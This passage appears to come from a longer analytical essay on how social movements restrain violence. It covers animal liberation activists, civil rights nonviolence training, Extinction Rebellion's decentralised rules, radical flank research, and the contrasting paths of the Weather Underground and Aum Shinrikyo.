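The last stage comes just after someone has gone too far, when members decide whether to accept what was done. Busher and colleagues found an unusual amount of braking then. For instance, after activists condemned the Bristol bombs, nobody used explosives of that kind again. This example may overstate the effect of the criticism, since the Justice Department was sending explosives by post three years later.

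The paper also describes four ways brakes produce restraint. Members can make rules and punish people who break them. They can change how others see the struggle, for example by convincing them that the public is on their side. They can decline to build up the means for greater violence, as animal liberationists did by never stockpiling weapons. They can also let people hold back without losing face.

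Hunt saboteurs badly needed the last of these. In 1991 Mike Hill, an 18-year-old saboteur, died after falling from a hunt vehicle. A vigil at the driver's house turned into a raid, and police made several arrests. Two years later 15-year-old Tom Worby died under a huntsman's truck. Many saboteurs wanted revenge, but the local ones, who would have faced the consequences, asked for calm, and the others respected this. Their request let people stay home without looking like cowards. Mann wondered afterwards whether the saboteurs' restraint was mature or just left them more vulnerable.

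Brakes on violence can fail. If a movement allows violence only as a last resort, members can justify it by claiming that they have run out of other options. Punishing radicals can also backfire. When the British National Party banned Combat 18, a violent group it had set up to protect its own meetings, it lost what influence it had over the group, which became more violent. A movement that disowns its most radical members may protect its reputation but lose its last chance to dissuade them from violence.

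### Restraint or policing?

None of this proves that any particular brake reduced violence. Busher and colleagues aimed to describe brakes and did not measure their effects. They chose three very different cases, all centred on Britain, and revised the typology 15 times to fit them. For the animal liberation case, they relied mostly on books, memoirs, magazines and news reports, and interviewed only two former activists and one academic. Activists also had reasons to condemn violence in public that had little to do with stopping it, such as avoiding the police.

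The typology doesn't measure how dangerous a group is. CREST, the British security research centre that funded the project, warns that a lot of braking can mean either that most members oppose violence or that more of them are pushing for it. A movement that constantly argues about violence could be safer than one that doesn't, or much closer to splitting.

The main rival explanation is that the state restrained the movement. Parliament passed a series of laws that made protest riskier, and courts used the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 to keep activists away from companies and their staff. A 2005 law made it a crime to threaten people into breaking contracts with animal-testing companies. Lawful and unlawful protests both declined from 2006, and SHAC closed in 2014, blaming repression.

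Ellefsen and Busher accept that policing largely brought the campaign down, but they think it leaves some things unexplained, such as why SHAC used milder tactics than the letter bombs of earlier years when it began in 1999, before the crackdown. Activists saw little need for bombs because these tactics were getting results. One activist recalled about ten people disrupting a champagne reception in London and knocking over a table. The next day's *Financial Times* carried witness accounts of a violent attack, and the company cut its ties with Huntingdon.

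Even at the height of the campaign, activists killed nobody, although they knew where their targets lived. Ellefsen and Busher argue that everyone took this limit for granted, which would explain why their interviewees barely mentioned it. But the interviewers had not asked about restraint, so the interviewees' silence is weak evidence of a shared moral limit. Murder also carried a life sentence throughout the period, so ordinary criminal law may have deterred killing long before the new laws. The law can't be the whole explanation, though, because many activists who risked long sentences for arson still checked for people before lighting the fire.

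When the campaign collapsed, its remaining members mostly turned to public persuasion and promoting veganism rather than going underground. Joan, a former organiser who had been to prison, put much of this down to "massive blatant fear". Others had concluded that they could not win without public support. The same person could have had both reasons, and might have preferred to give the second because it is more dignified. Violence escalated somewhat abroad, with explosive and incendiary attacks on Huntingdon-related targets in mainland Europe in 2009, so British policing may have moved some of it there.

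Policing seems to explain the fall in protest better than it explains the lack of killings. It also appears to have made some activists more dangerous. Dave, who had served time for ALF actions, said that if police arrested activists for shouting outside a laboratory, the activists might as well do something more militant. Another organiser remembered secret attacks becoming more frequent and more serious as police clamped down on open protest. In *The Unintended Consequences*, Ellefsen (2021) concludes that repression radicalised some activists, discouraged lawful protest and left the campaign's targets worse off.

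The arrests that ended the Animal Liberation Leagues in 1984 did similar damage. League members had trained to stay calm and entered laboratories in daylight, showing others that careful, open raids could work. The raids were illegal, and the police could hardly ignore them. But the arrests left activists who argued for gentler tactics without their best example.

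## The US civil rights movement and Extinction Rebellion

Staying calm under attack, as the Animal Liberation Leagues tried to do, takes practice. The best-known training began in Nashville, Tennessee, in the late 1950s, when the Methodist minister James Lawson taught black and white students to take blows without hitting back. Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement founded in Britain in 2018, asked thousands of people to accept arrest. Both movements wanted members to endure suffering without harming anyone. But civil rights organisers also tried to control when and how people protested, while Extinction Rebellion mostly left that to whoever wanted to act.

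### Lawson's workshops

Lawson went to prison for refusing the draft during the Korean War and later learned about Gandhi's methods during three years of mission work in India (Clark and Coy, 2015). Martin Luther King met him in 1957 and urged him to teach nonviolence in the South.

The workshops began with reading and debate. John Lewis, then a student and later a congressman, told an interviewer for the University of Virginia that a small group met every Tuesday at 6.30 pm in a Methodist church near Fisk University. They debated the world's religions, civil disobedience and what Gandhi had attempted in South Africa. According to *James Lawson 22 September 1928*, an obituary in Peace News, the students then decided to fight to desegregate the city, starting with the lunch counters of the downtown department stores.

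The students then role-played. Some acted as white racists, shouting insults and hitting the others, who practised protecting themselves without retaliating. In an Associated Press interview carried by WSLS (2021), a Virginia television station, Angeline Butler, who was 15 when she started at Fisk, compared the exercise to building an army.

Late in 1959 the students held test sit-ins. They sat down at a counter, left when the staff asked them to, and went back to the church to discuss what had happened. They learned how each store would react, at a stage when a mistake would have done little harm.

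For the real sit-ins, Lewis and another student, Bernard Lafayette, wrote a list of rules. Protesters were to sit up straight and face the counter, stay polite, and keep entrances and aisles clear. They were not to hit back, curse or laugh, or to leave their seats without permission from their group's leader. The leader also handled questions and reports of serious incidents.

The campaign soon had more volunteers than it had trained. Truthout reports that about 500 new volunteers crowded into Nashville's First Baptist Church in February 1960, after a sit-in in Greensboro, North Carolina, had made national news. The historian Taylor Branch writes in *Parting the Waters* that Lawson and other older advisers wanted to wait, because the newcomers were untrained and there was almost no money for bail. The students insisted on starting the next day. Lawson was the movement's most respected teacher,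 but he could not call off the sit-in by himself, so he gave the newcomers a crash course that night.

Two weeks later white youths beat students at the counters, and the police arrested about 80 of the students. Other students took their seats. Lawson kept running the workshops throughout, and said in an interview quoted by the Nashville Scene that the movement itself served as "a training ground". Vanderbilt University expelled him for his part in the sit-ins. The downtown stores began serving black customers at the counters in May. Black shoppers had also been boycotting the stores for weeks, so the students' discipline was only part of the pressure.

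### The Birmingham pledge

In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, organisers set out the movement's discipline in ten commandments on a card that volunteers signed. King later reprinted them in *Why We Can't Wait*. In the text reproduced by Claremont McKenna College, signers first pledge "my person and my body" to the nonviolent movement. They also promised to meditate daily on the life of Jesus, to seek "justice and reconciliation- not victory", and to treat friend and foe with ordinary courtesy. The last three commandments, slightly adapted in Vineyard USA's *Ten Commandments*, were to refrain from violence "of fist, tongue, or heart", to stay healthy, and to follow the directions of the movement and of the captain on a demonstration.

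Nobody measured identity fusion in Birmingham, but the pledge's opening words come very close to describing it. Signers combined that devotion with a promise not to hurt anyone and to obey a named person on the day. Bhamwiki's *Nonviolence pledge* lists other jobs that signers could circle at the bottom of the card, such as driving, cooking for volunteers, typing and answering phones. King wrote that volunteers handed over their weapons, and that organisers would send people to demonstrate only if they had shown they could endure violence without retaliating. People who doubted their own temper could take one of the other jobs instead of dropping out or pretending they could stay calm.

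### Who could call it off

Leaders did stop protests when onlookers became violent or might become so. In Albany, Georgia, in July 1962, bystanders threw bottles and stones at the police during a march, and King suspended demonstrations for a day of penance. In Birmingham the following May, James Bevel, one of Lawson's former students, saw guns and knives among the onlookers, borrowed a police bullhorn and told everyone to go home. The onlookers had not signed a pledge of nonviolence, and a week later crowds rioted after bombs hit King's brother's house and the motel where King had been staying.

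Using this power could damage trust within the movement. At Selma, Alabama, in March 1965, King led about 2,000 people onto a bridge where troopers had beaten marchers two days earlier, knelt in prayer, and turned the march round. Most of the marchers had not known he planned to turn back. He was trying to respect a court order, and perhaps prevented another beating, but many younger activists felt deceived.

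No single leader controlled the movement either. In May 1961 the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) gave up its Freedom Ride, a bus journey to test desegregation on interstate routes, after mobs burned one bus and beat the riders. In Nashville, Diane Nash, another of Lawson's students, decided with her colleagues that stopping would teach segregationists that violence worked. Federal officials pressed them to stay at home. Before sending new riders, Nash asked CORE's director, James Farmer, who warned her that continuing could be suicide but agreed. The new riders were also beaten, and jailed. That autumn federal regulators banned segregation in interstate bus travel and terminals.

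This step was daring and many sympathisers opposed it, but it turned out well. It was also a collective decision, debated by a committee that had worked together for over a year and made with the original organisers' consent. The volunteers faced most of the danger.

### Guns and the end of SNCC's nonviolence

The movement was nonviolent in public, but its members often had armed protection. King applied for a gun permit after a bomb hit his home in 1956, and later gave up guns. In Jonesboro, Louisiana, in 1964, black men, some of them war veterans, began guarding CORE workers and black neighbourhoods against the Ku Klux Klan. The guards became the Deacons for Defense and Justice. When whites attacked demonstrators during a march in Bogalusa in July 1965, a Deacon shot and wounded one of the attackers.

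In his 2004 history of the Deacons, Lance Hill argues that armed self-defence in Bogalusa forced the federal government to act against the Klan, which peaceful protest there had failed to do. His argument is plausible, since the federal government did go to court against the local Klan that month. But the Deacons were defending a campaign that made its demands peacefully, under a Civil Rights Act that mass nonviolent protest had helped to win. Their example is good evidence that nonviolent marchers may need protection when the police refuse to provide it. It provides little evidence about attacking opponents first, which the Deacons did not do.

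The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) is stronger evidence against the idea that training lasts. Its founding statement, which Lawson drafted in 1960, opens by calling nonviolence "the foundation of our purpose" (SNCC Digital Gateway, *James Lawson*). Within four years, many of its organisers in rural Mississippi were living with families who kept loaded guns. In 1966 members replaced Lewis as chairman with Stokely Carmichael, who popularised the slogan "Black Power". His successor, H. Rap Brown, urged black people to arm themselves, and in 1969 the group changed "Nonviolent" in its name to "National".

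Six years of beatings and murders that the federal government did little to prevent explain much of this, as does the Democratic Party's refusal in 1964 to seat a delegation that black Mississippians had risked their lives to elect. SNCC had also grown well beyond the Nashville students, and many newer members saw nonviolence as a tactic they could drop if it stopped working. Lewis, who had spent months in Lawson's Tuesday workshops, remained committed to nonviolence all his life. He may already have been inclined that way, since the students chose to keep attending.

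### Anyone may act in its name

Extinction Rebellion grew much faster. In December 2017 Roger Hallam, one of its founders, wrote a strategy paper arguing that the truth about climate change would make most people disengage but frighten 1 to 5 per cent into action. *Extinction Rebellion*, a scholarly overview by Carvalho and Gardner, describes how some of his colleagues thought they needed more preparation before asking people to risk prison. The movement went ahead anyway, and in April 2019 it occupied bridges and junctions in London for two weeks. Nearly three quarters of the participants had been to ten demonstrations or fewer.

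Extinction Rebellion's central rule resembles the Animal Liberation Front's. *XR UK Ways of Working and Constitution* says that anyone who pursues the movement's goals and keeps its ten principles can act in its name without asking permission. The principles forbid physical violence, covert action and "significant property damage", the last because it could put other participants at risk by association. People who take on a task should seek advice but may ignore it, and they should help to clean up if things go wrong.

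Affinity groups of about ten people who trust one another carry out most protests. Carvalho and Gardner explain that when larger teams make decisions together, they ask whether a proposal is "safe enough to try", a much weaker standard than agreement that it is a good idea.

Extinction Rebellion does have nonviolent discipline. It offers training in direct action, and at major protests it uses trained de-escalators in white high-visibility vests. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Rebel Code* bans weapons, alcohol and verbal abuse, and says that people who break the code may have to leave. These rules cover how people behave during a protest, but they leave each group to judge whether the protest is wise, and the unilateralist's curse arises from such separate judgments.

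### Drones at Heathrow

After its success in April 2019, Extinction Rebellion announced that it would close Heathrow airport in June and July with what it called a swarm of drones, The Independent reported. It then postponed the plan until later that year. XR Youth demanded that the movement drop it. In late July, Extinction Rebellion called the plan too divisive and said it would neither condone nor support it as designed. According to HuffPost UK, it also admitted that the dispute had revealed "ageism" in how it made decisions.

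The plan's supporters, including Hallam, formed a separate group called Heathrow Pause. Extinction Rebellion UK required the group to make clear that the action was independent, and barred it from using the movement's money, offices, teams or personal data. Nobody could claim living expenses for working on the action, and members who spoke to the media had to say which group they were speaking for.

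Heathrow Pause also had its own limits. According to an internal message published in City AM's *Climate change activists threaten drone chaos in Heathrow airport protest*, members would fly toy drones inside the restricted zone but outside the flight paths, and expected the airport to ground all flights in response. They expected long prison sentences. In September the police arrested several of them, including Hallam, who had not yet flown a drone. The airport kept its runways open.

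The objectors could not prevent the action, but they kept the movement's name and money out of it. Refusing support had also been the animal liberationists' main sanction, and it worked fairly well here. But the group might still have misjudged the danger of drones near an airport, and distancing the movement from the action would not have protected passengers from that mistake.

### Canning Town

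A month later an affinity group did use the name. On Tuesday 15 October 2019, during another two weeks of protest, activists announced that they would disrupt London's public transport. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Today’s tube action* (2019), published two days later, says that the plan met "overwhelming opposition" inside the movement. A team that supports members facing prison passed the objections to the planners. Some planners withdrew, but the others went ahead on Thursday morning and climbed onto trains at Stratford, Canning Town and Shadwell.

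The Independent obtained an internal Telegram poll in which 72 per cent of more than 3,800 respondents called the plan a "bad idea no matter how it's done". Another 14 per cent opposed it if people might be blocked underground. Because the trains stood at platforms above ground, only the 72 per cent clearly opposed what took place. Liam Norton of Extinction Rebellion also gave Dazed a figure of about 72 per cent. The poll's sample was not representative, but sampling error could hardly turn a majority that large into support.

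Norton explained that groups which kept to the ten principles were largely free to do what they wanted, so the poll was not binding. The feedback persuaded only the people who had doubts, which left the decision to those who were most certain.

At Canning Town, angry commuters dragged two protesters off the roof of a train and attacked a man who was filming for the movement's Facebook page. The protesters had targeted public transport at rush hour in a fairly poor part of London. Extinction Rebellion apologised to the commuters the same day, but also praised the courage of those who had climbed the trains. The group admitted in its statement that "very few people in XR wanted this to happen". Senior figures later called the action a mistake (Tarrant, 2019, *Extinction Rebellion*).

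Despite the anger, the effect on public opinion is unclear. YouGov found that 60 per cent of Britons had more sympathy with the commuters, but that support for the movement's actions fell only from 37 to 36 per cent.

Juries were divided too. One convicted protesters over the Canning Town protest after the judge ruled that their right to protest gave them no defence. According to the London Review of Books, the foreman read a statement that the verdict rested purely on the law and that the jurors wholeheartedly supported the cause. The Independent's *Extinction Rebellion activists cleared by jury over rush-hour train protest* reports that another jury unanimously acquitted two clergy and an 85-year-old former lecturer who had held up a train at Shadwell for 77 minutes.

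### Later tactics

Before Canning Town, Extinction Rebellion had already tightened its procedure for national actions by requiring other teams to examine proposals first, but this requirement did not cover grassroots groups. After the protest, Extinction Rebellion promised to take better account of members' feedback, and in 2023 it adopted a new version of its constitution. But *Our Culture*, a current page of Extinction Rebellion UK's handbook, still says that people need no permission.

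Extinction Rebellion changed its tactics more than the rule. In a statement called "We quit", published on 31 December 2022, it said that emissions were still rising after four years of protest and announced that it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its main tactic. DW quotes its new aim of putting "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". According to The Canary, spokeswoman Marijn van de Geer agreed in a television interview that earlier tactics had alienated the public.

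Carvalho and Gardner cite an analysis of the British press that found no more favourable coverage after Extinction Rebellion adopted gentler tactics. They also count 420 local groups in Britain in June 2021 and 230 in May 2024. The Canning Town action can't account for all of that decline, because the pandemic had halted much of the movement's momentum and some of the missing groups may have been inactive for years before anyone removed them from the list.

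Some activists who wanted more disruption formed new groups, such as Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil. Just Stop Oil was openly hierarchical. Its members blocked roads and threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh. Courts jailed several of them, some for years. In 2025 the group ended its street protests, saying the government had adopted its demand for no new oil and gas licences.

By 2026 Extinction Rebellion's protests were mostly theatrical. In September its supporters marched through London behind a giant casserole, banging saucepans, to demand the full text of a government report on ecological collapse. *Where Are the Climate Protests?* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the civil liberties group Liberty blames the lull in protest on new laws, including one against "cumulative disruption". This makes it hard to know how much of the restraint is still voluntary.

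Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory for common sense”* (2026) reports that in November a jury cleared five people of conspiring to damage the London headquarters of Rupert Murdoch's newspapers, where windows were broken during a protest in 2022. On 5 December hundreds of people marched through London against the power of AI companies. Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, says the campaign group Pull the Plug organised the march, while Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, says Extinction Rebellion also organised it.

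### Do radicals help moderates?

People who defend extreme tactics often concede that the public dislikes such tactics, but argue that they make moderates look reasonable. Sociologists call a movement's extreme wing's influence on its moderates, whether helpful or harmful, a radical flank effect. In 1984, Herbert Haines argued that militants had helped moderates in the civil rights movement, after examining the finances of civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. As black protest became more militant, white donors, foundations and companies gave much more to moderate groups. SNCC lost outside money after it turned to Black Power. However, Haines could not observe how much moderates would have received without the militants, and the moderates' own successes may have attracted some of the money.

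In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate. Participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one. When the radical group used extreme tactics, participants supported the moderate group more, because it seemed less radical by comparison. Support for the moderate group did not increase when the radical group had extreme demands but used ordinary tactics.

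In a 2024 paper, Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory by surveying about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else may explain part of this small rise. The protests were also nonviolent, so the study did not test whether bombs or beatings would help.

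Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had earlier found in several experiments that blocking highways or vandalising property reduced support for the protesters' movement, because observers identified less with the protesters. The two sets of findings are compatible if the public can tell the groups apart, since moderates gain from a contrast with radicals. By this reasoning, Heathrow Pause was less of a threat to Extinction Rebellion than the Canning Town protest was, because it used a separate name. A rule that lets any group use a movement's name removes this contrast, which is supposed to be the main benefit of a radical flank.

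The evidence on violent protest is mixed but mostly unfavourable. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of black-led protests in the 1960s found that white voters in counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats. Violent protests, mainly the riots after King's assassination, moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, possibly enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. Ryan Enos and colleagues, however, found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, local support for spending on public schools rose and more people registered as Democrats. Riots are crowd reactions to an outrage, such as King's murder, so they are a poor model for an attack that a small group plans in secret.

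### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

The most influential evidence for nonviolence comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference largely to the number of participants. Old people, parents and cautious people can join a strike or a boycott, and the average nonviolent campaign had about four times as many participants as the average violent one. In a large campaign, soldiers and officials are also more likely to know someone among the protesters and refuse orders.

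Movements did not choose their methods at random, and people may take up arms where peaceful protest is already hopeless. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for factors such as the type of government and how harshly it responded, but nobody can adjust for everything. Peaceful campaigns that collapse early may also never grow large enough to be counted, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it is.

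Other critics object to the label "nonviolent" because many of the campaigns it is applied to included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) studied 103 undemocratic countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that riots made political liberalisation more likely. Alexei Anisin (2020) added cases he thought were missing, separated out campaigns with stone-throwing and similar unarmed violence, and found that these did at least as well as wholly peaceful ones. If these findings are right, perfect discipline matters less than Lawson believed, at least against a dictatorship. But both studies describe mass movements in which some people threw things, which is far less violent than bombing or assassination.

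Armed groups alongside a peaceful campaign seem less useful. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined 106 nonviolent campaigns and found that a violent flank had no consistent effect on success. Violent flanks tended to reduce participation, which made success less likely. Some campaigns with armed allies still won, as in South Africa.

Nonviolence has also become less effective. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010. They still succeeded more often than violent revolutions, of which only 8 per cent succeeded. Chenoweth suggests several reasons for the decline, including smaller campaigns, governments that have learned to divide movements, and too much reliance on street demonstrations.

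Extinction Rebellion drew a bolder conclusion from this research. It claims in its principles that no regime in the twentieth century withstood an uprising with the active participation of up to 3.5 per cent of the population, which in Britain would mean about two million people. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, and warned against treating the figure as a law. As Carvalho and Gardner note, critics also object that Extinction Rebellion applied findings from undemocratic countries to democracies. Overthrowing a dictator is a different task from getting an elected parliament to change its energy policy. The movement also never had close to two million people on the streets.

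## The Weather Underground and Aum Shinrikyo

The largest student movement in the United States fell apart in 1969, the same year that the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee dropped "Nonviolent" from its name. Within months, members of one faction, later known as the Weather Underground, were building a bomb to kill soldiers at a dance. The bomb went off early and killed three of the faction's members. Its leaders then stopped attacking people but kept using bombs. The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, never pulled back in this way, and ordered the murders of followers and critics for six years before they attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995.

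Members of both groups believed that a catastrophe was under way and that most people were ignoring it. Many peaceful people have believed this too, so the belief alone can't explain what the two groups did.

### From 100,000 students to 400 militants

Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) began in 1960 with moderate aims. According to a 1975 U.S. Senate report, its 1962 manifesto called on black Americans, students, peace groups and liberals to work together to realign the Democratic Party. By late 1968 SDS had perhaps 100,000 members, many of whom had marched for years against the Vietnam War as it kept growing. SDS split at its June 1969 convention, and a faction called Weatherman took over the national office. Its members thought that the Vietnamese and black Americans were already fighting a worldwide revolution, and that white radicals who only marched were leaving them to die alone.

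That October, Weatherman called young people to Chicago to fight the police. The leaders hoped for thousands, but only a few hundred came. They smashed windows, and the police shot six of them. Fred Hampton, the local leader of the Black Panthers, whom Weatherman greatly admired, called the action "Custeristic", after General Custer, who led his men to slaughter at Little Bighorn. In December the police shot Hampton dead in his bed, which convinced many in Weatherman that the government was already at war with them.

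*Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2008) calls what happened to SDS "condensation." When a state cracks down on protesters, most decide that the risk is too great and go home. A few become more committed, often because of what the police did to their friends, and after several crackdowns only a tiny, very radical group remains. Counter Extremism Project's *Weather Underground* puts the faction's membership in 1969 at about 400, or roughly one for every 250 members SDS had at its peak.

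The other 249 had lived through the same war and many of the same police charges. In November 1969 about half a million people marched peacefully in Washington. In *Clandestine Political Violence*, the sociologist della Porta (2013) stresses that tiny minorities turn to underground violence under conditions that make other people more moderate, so conditions alone are a poor explanation. *Disappearing Social Movements* (2006) compares 16 underground left-wing groups in the United States, Japan, Germany and Italy, and finds that activists went underground because of increased repression, particular ideologies and personal ties.

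Weatherman's leaders also chose to cut themselves off. Fifth Estate's *SDS Weatherman War Council* (1970) reports that about 400 people, including some of the faction's critics, met in Flint, Michigan, at the end of December to practise karate and hear the leaders present their political line. Bernardine Dohrn, one of the leaders, admitted that they had made many mistakes. She also spoke approvingly of the Manson family's recent murders, a remark she has since called ironic. At Flint the leaders decided to go underground and close down SDS, the one organisation whose members could still have argued with them.

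### Criticism sessions and the townhouse bomb

Weatherman's members lived in collectives. In their memoirs, Mark Rudd and Cathy Wilkerson describe criticism sessions, sometimes lasting through the night, in which the group attacked one member's faults and lack of courage. Leaders broke up couples because love for one person competed with loyalty to the group. Members who objected could leave, and many did, so the collectives steadily lost the people most likely to say no.

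McCauley and Moskalenko cite Weatherman as an example of members competing to be the most radical. Their source is a book by Peter Collier and David Horowitz, two former radicals who had turned against the left, but the members' own memoirs describe much the same thing. Laboratory groups show a milder version of this behavior. When strangers who already lean towards one side of an issue discuss it, their average opinion moves further to that side. They also report the new opinion on private questionnaires, so politeness alone does not explain the shift.

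McCauley and Moskalenko think two explanations are needed for this shift. In a like-minded group, most of the new arguments people hear support what they already believe. Members also admire whoever goes a little further than the rest, and nobody wants to seem less devoted than average. A collective that has spent all night attacking a member for cowardice strengthens both effects considerably.

In February 1970 the New York collective firebombed the home of a judge who was hearing a case against 21 Black Panthers. His family was asleep inside, but nobody was hurt. The collective then decided to bomb a dance for non-commissioned officers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. On 6 March the bomb exploded in the Manhattan townhouse where they were making it, killing Ted Gold, Diana Oughton and Terry Robbins. Wilkerson, whose father owned the house, escaped, as did another woman.

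*Whither the Weatherman* quotes an account of the collective's last days that the group wrote nine months later. Many members had not slept for days, and "personal relationships were full of guilt and fear". They had come to see armed struggle as the only legitimate way to act, and to behave as though "only those who die are proven revolutionaries". Members had to prove their worth by showing they were willing to die, and they were to show it by carrying out a plan to kill other people.

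### Why the Weather Underground changed its line

The Weatherman Underground (1970) declared a "state of war" in its first communiqué, in May 1970, and described its job as leading "white kids into armed revolution". The surviving leaders were evidently still committed, but at about the same time they met in northern California and decided to bomb only property and to telephone warnings first. They also expelled John Jacobs, the leading advocate of deadlier attacks.

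Over the next five years the group bombed about two dozen targets, including the Capitol and the Pentagon, and killed nobody, although a bomb at New York's police headquarters slightly injured several people. The group was also lucky, because a telephone warning can't guarantee that everyone has left a building.

The leaders explained the change in a December 1970 statement, addressed to the wider movement "not as military leaders but as tribes at council". They accepted that the townhouse group had neglected safety, but said technical inexperience was not the only problem. The members who died had stopped believing that white young people would ever rebel. If they were right, a massacre could not lose the group any support. The leaders now thought young people could be won over, so they had reason to care what young people would think of a bomb at a dance.

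They also depended on such people. Fugitives need money, places to sleep and friends who won't talk, and most of those willing to help the Weather Underground would not have helped it commit murder. Malthaner and Waldmann (2014), in *The Radical Milieu*, point out that the sympathisers around a violent group can restrain it as well as support it. In September 1970 the Weather Underground helped Timothy Leary, who promoted LSD, to escape from prison. This was an unusual priority for a guerrilla army, but a good way to please the counterculture.

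Sympathisers did not all want the same thing from the group. In *Panther 21*, imprisoned Panthers replied to the December statement. The New York collective had attacked the judge in their case. They praised the group for its actions, "by which revolutionaries gauge each other", and said they could sense its frustration and isolation. The leaders might have found it harder to step back if these had been the only outsiders whose respect mattered.

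Grief and self-interest must have mattered too. Oughton had been the partner of Bill Ayers, a leader of the group, and a mass killing would have brought a far bigger manhunt. In their account, the leaders also put most of the blame on three dead people and one they had expelled. Rudd, one of the leaders, later admitted that he had known about the Fort Dix plan and not objected.

Still, the change is strong evidence that the group's violence did not depend only on how firmly its members believed. The same people stopped trying to kill while keeping the same enemy and hope of revolution. Their hierarchy probably helped, since the leaders could impose a limit on violence on every remaining collective and expel the man who opposed it.

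The limit did not outlast the organisation, which broke up in 1976 and 1977. In 1981 Kathy Boudin, the other survivor of the townhouse explosion, and David Gilbert, another former member, helped members of the Black Liberation Army rob an armoured truck near New York. The robbers killed a guard and two police officers.

### Aum Shinrikyo's apocalypse

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind yoga teacher, started a small group in Tokyo in 1984 and named it Aum Shinrikyo in 1987. He mixed Buddhist and Hindu practices with prophecies from the Book of Revelation. At first he taught that Aum could avert a coming world war if enough people joined and reached enlightenment. Later he taught that Armageddon was certain and that only his followers would survive it, and he moved the date closer. In *Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* (2000), Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, connects this change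 to slow recruitment and growing opposition from members' families.

Like the townhouse collective, Aum's leaders had given up on most of the people outside the group, but their doctrine went much further and treated murder as a kindness to the victim. Asahara took *poa*, a Tibetan Buddhist term for helping a dying person's consciousness to a better rebirth, and applied it to murder. He taught that an enlightened master could see when someone was building up bad karma and have that person killed to spare them worse lives to come. Only Asahara could decide when such a killing was called for.

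By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan. More than 1,000 were renunciants, who handed over their property, broke off contact with their families and lived in communes, many of them at the foot of Mount Fuji. They slept and ate little and spent long hours on Asahara's teachings. Asahara treated a follower's doubts about him as a spiritual failing that more training would cure.

### From a hidden death to the subway

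The first death, in 1988, seems to have been an accident. A follower died during a harsh ascetic exercise, and the leaders secretly burned the body because a scandal could have kept Aum from getting the legal recognition it was seeking. Shuji Taguchi, a member who knew about the death, then wanted to leave. In February 1989 senior disciples strangled him on Asahara's orders.

That November, members broke into the home of Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for the families of followers, and murdered him, his wife and their 14-month-old son. The police did not solve the case for six years. Three months after the murders, Asahara and 24 disciples stood for parliament, and all lost badly. Five people were already dead by the time of this humiliation, which people sometimes treat as the start of Aum's violence.

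McCauley and Moskalenko describe this kind of progress as a slippery slope. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, participants believed they were giving a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, and about 60 per cent continued to the strongest shock when an experimenter told them to. In one variation, the experimenter left the room and a supposed fellow participant suggested raising the shocks, and 20 per cent still continued to the strongest. Each shock was only slightly worse than the last, so refusing meant admitting that the last one had been wrong too. Aum's leaders also had reason to continue because each new crime protected them from punishment for an earlier one. The gap between 60 and 20 per cent suggests how much an authority adds to the pressure to continue, and Aum's disciples had an authority they believed could read their karma.

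Leaving became more dangerous as the leaders had more to hide. By 1994 they were locking up suspected spies and people who tried to escape. That January they caught Kotaro Ochida and another former member, who had come back to rescue the other man's mother. Asahara told the son that he could go free if he killed Ochida, and the son strangled him. In June members killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto by releasing sarin, a nerve agent, near the lodgings of judges who were hearing a land dispute involving Aum.

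In March 1995 Aum's leaders learned that the police were about to raid their buildings. Asahara discussed an attack with senior disciples on the way back from a dinner. Two days later, on 20 March, five members released sarin in trains on three subway lines, while five others drove them to and from the stations. The attack killed 14 people, and thousands needed medical treatment. Aum's prophecy had made mass death thinkable, but the leaders attacked when they did because they feared arrest. Japanese courts found that the main purpose of the attack was to disrupt the investigation.

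One of the five was Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon. According to Haruki Murakami's book *Underground*, he looked at a woman sitting opposite him, realised she might die, and went ahead. Kerry Noble, the American who gave up his plan to bomb a gay church, had also looked at the people around him. Hayashi felt the same reluctance, but he had orders from a man he considered enlightened.

### Isolation, control and belief

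| | Weatherman, early 1970 | Weather Underground, after mid-1970 | Aum's communes, 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about outsiders | Most white Americans are beyond persuasion | Young white people can be won over | Nearly everyone outside Aum is doomed |
| Outside ties | Few, and couples must separate | Helpers in the counterculture | Renunciants give up their families |
| Control by leaders | Strong pressure, but collectives plan their own attacks | Leaders set limits on targets | One man decides who may die |
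| Cost of leaving | Losing one's friends and purpose | The same, plus a risk of arrest | Imprisonment, sometimes death |

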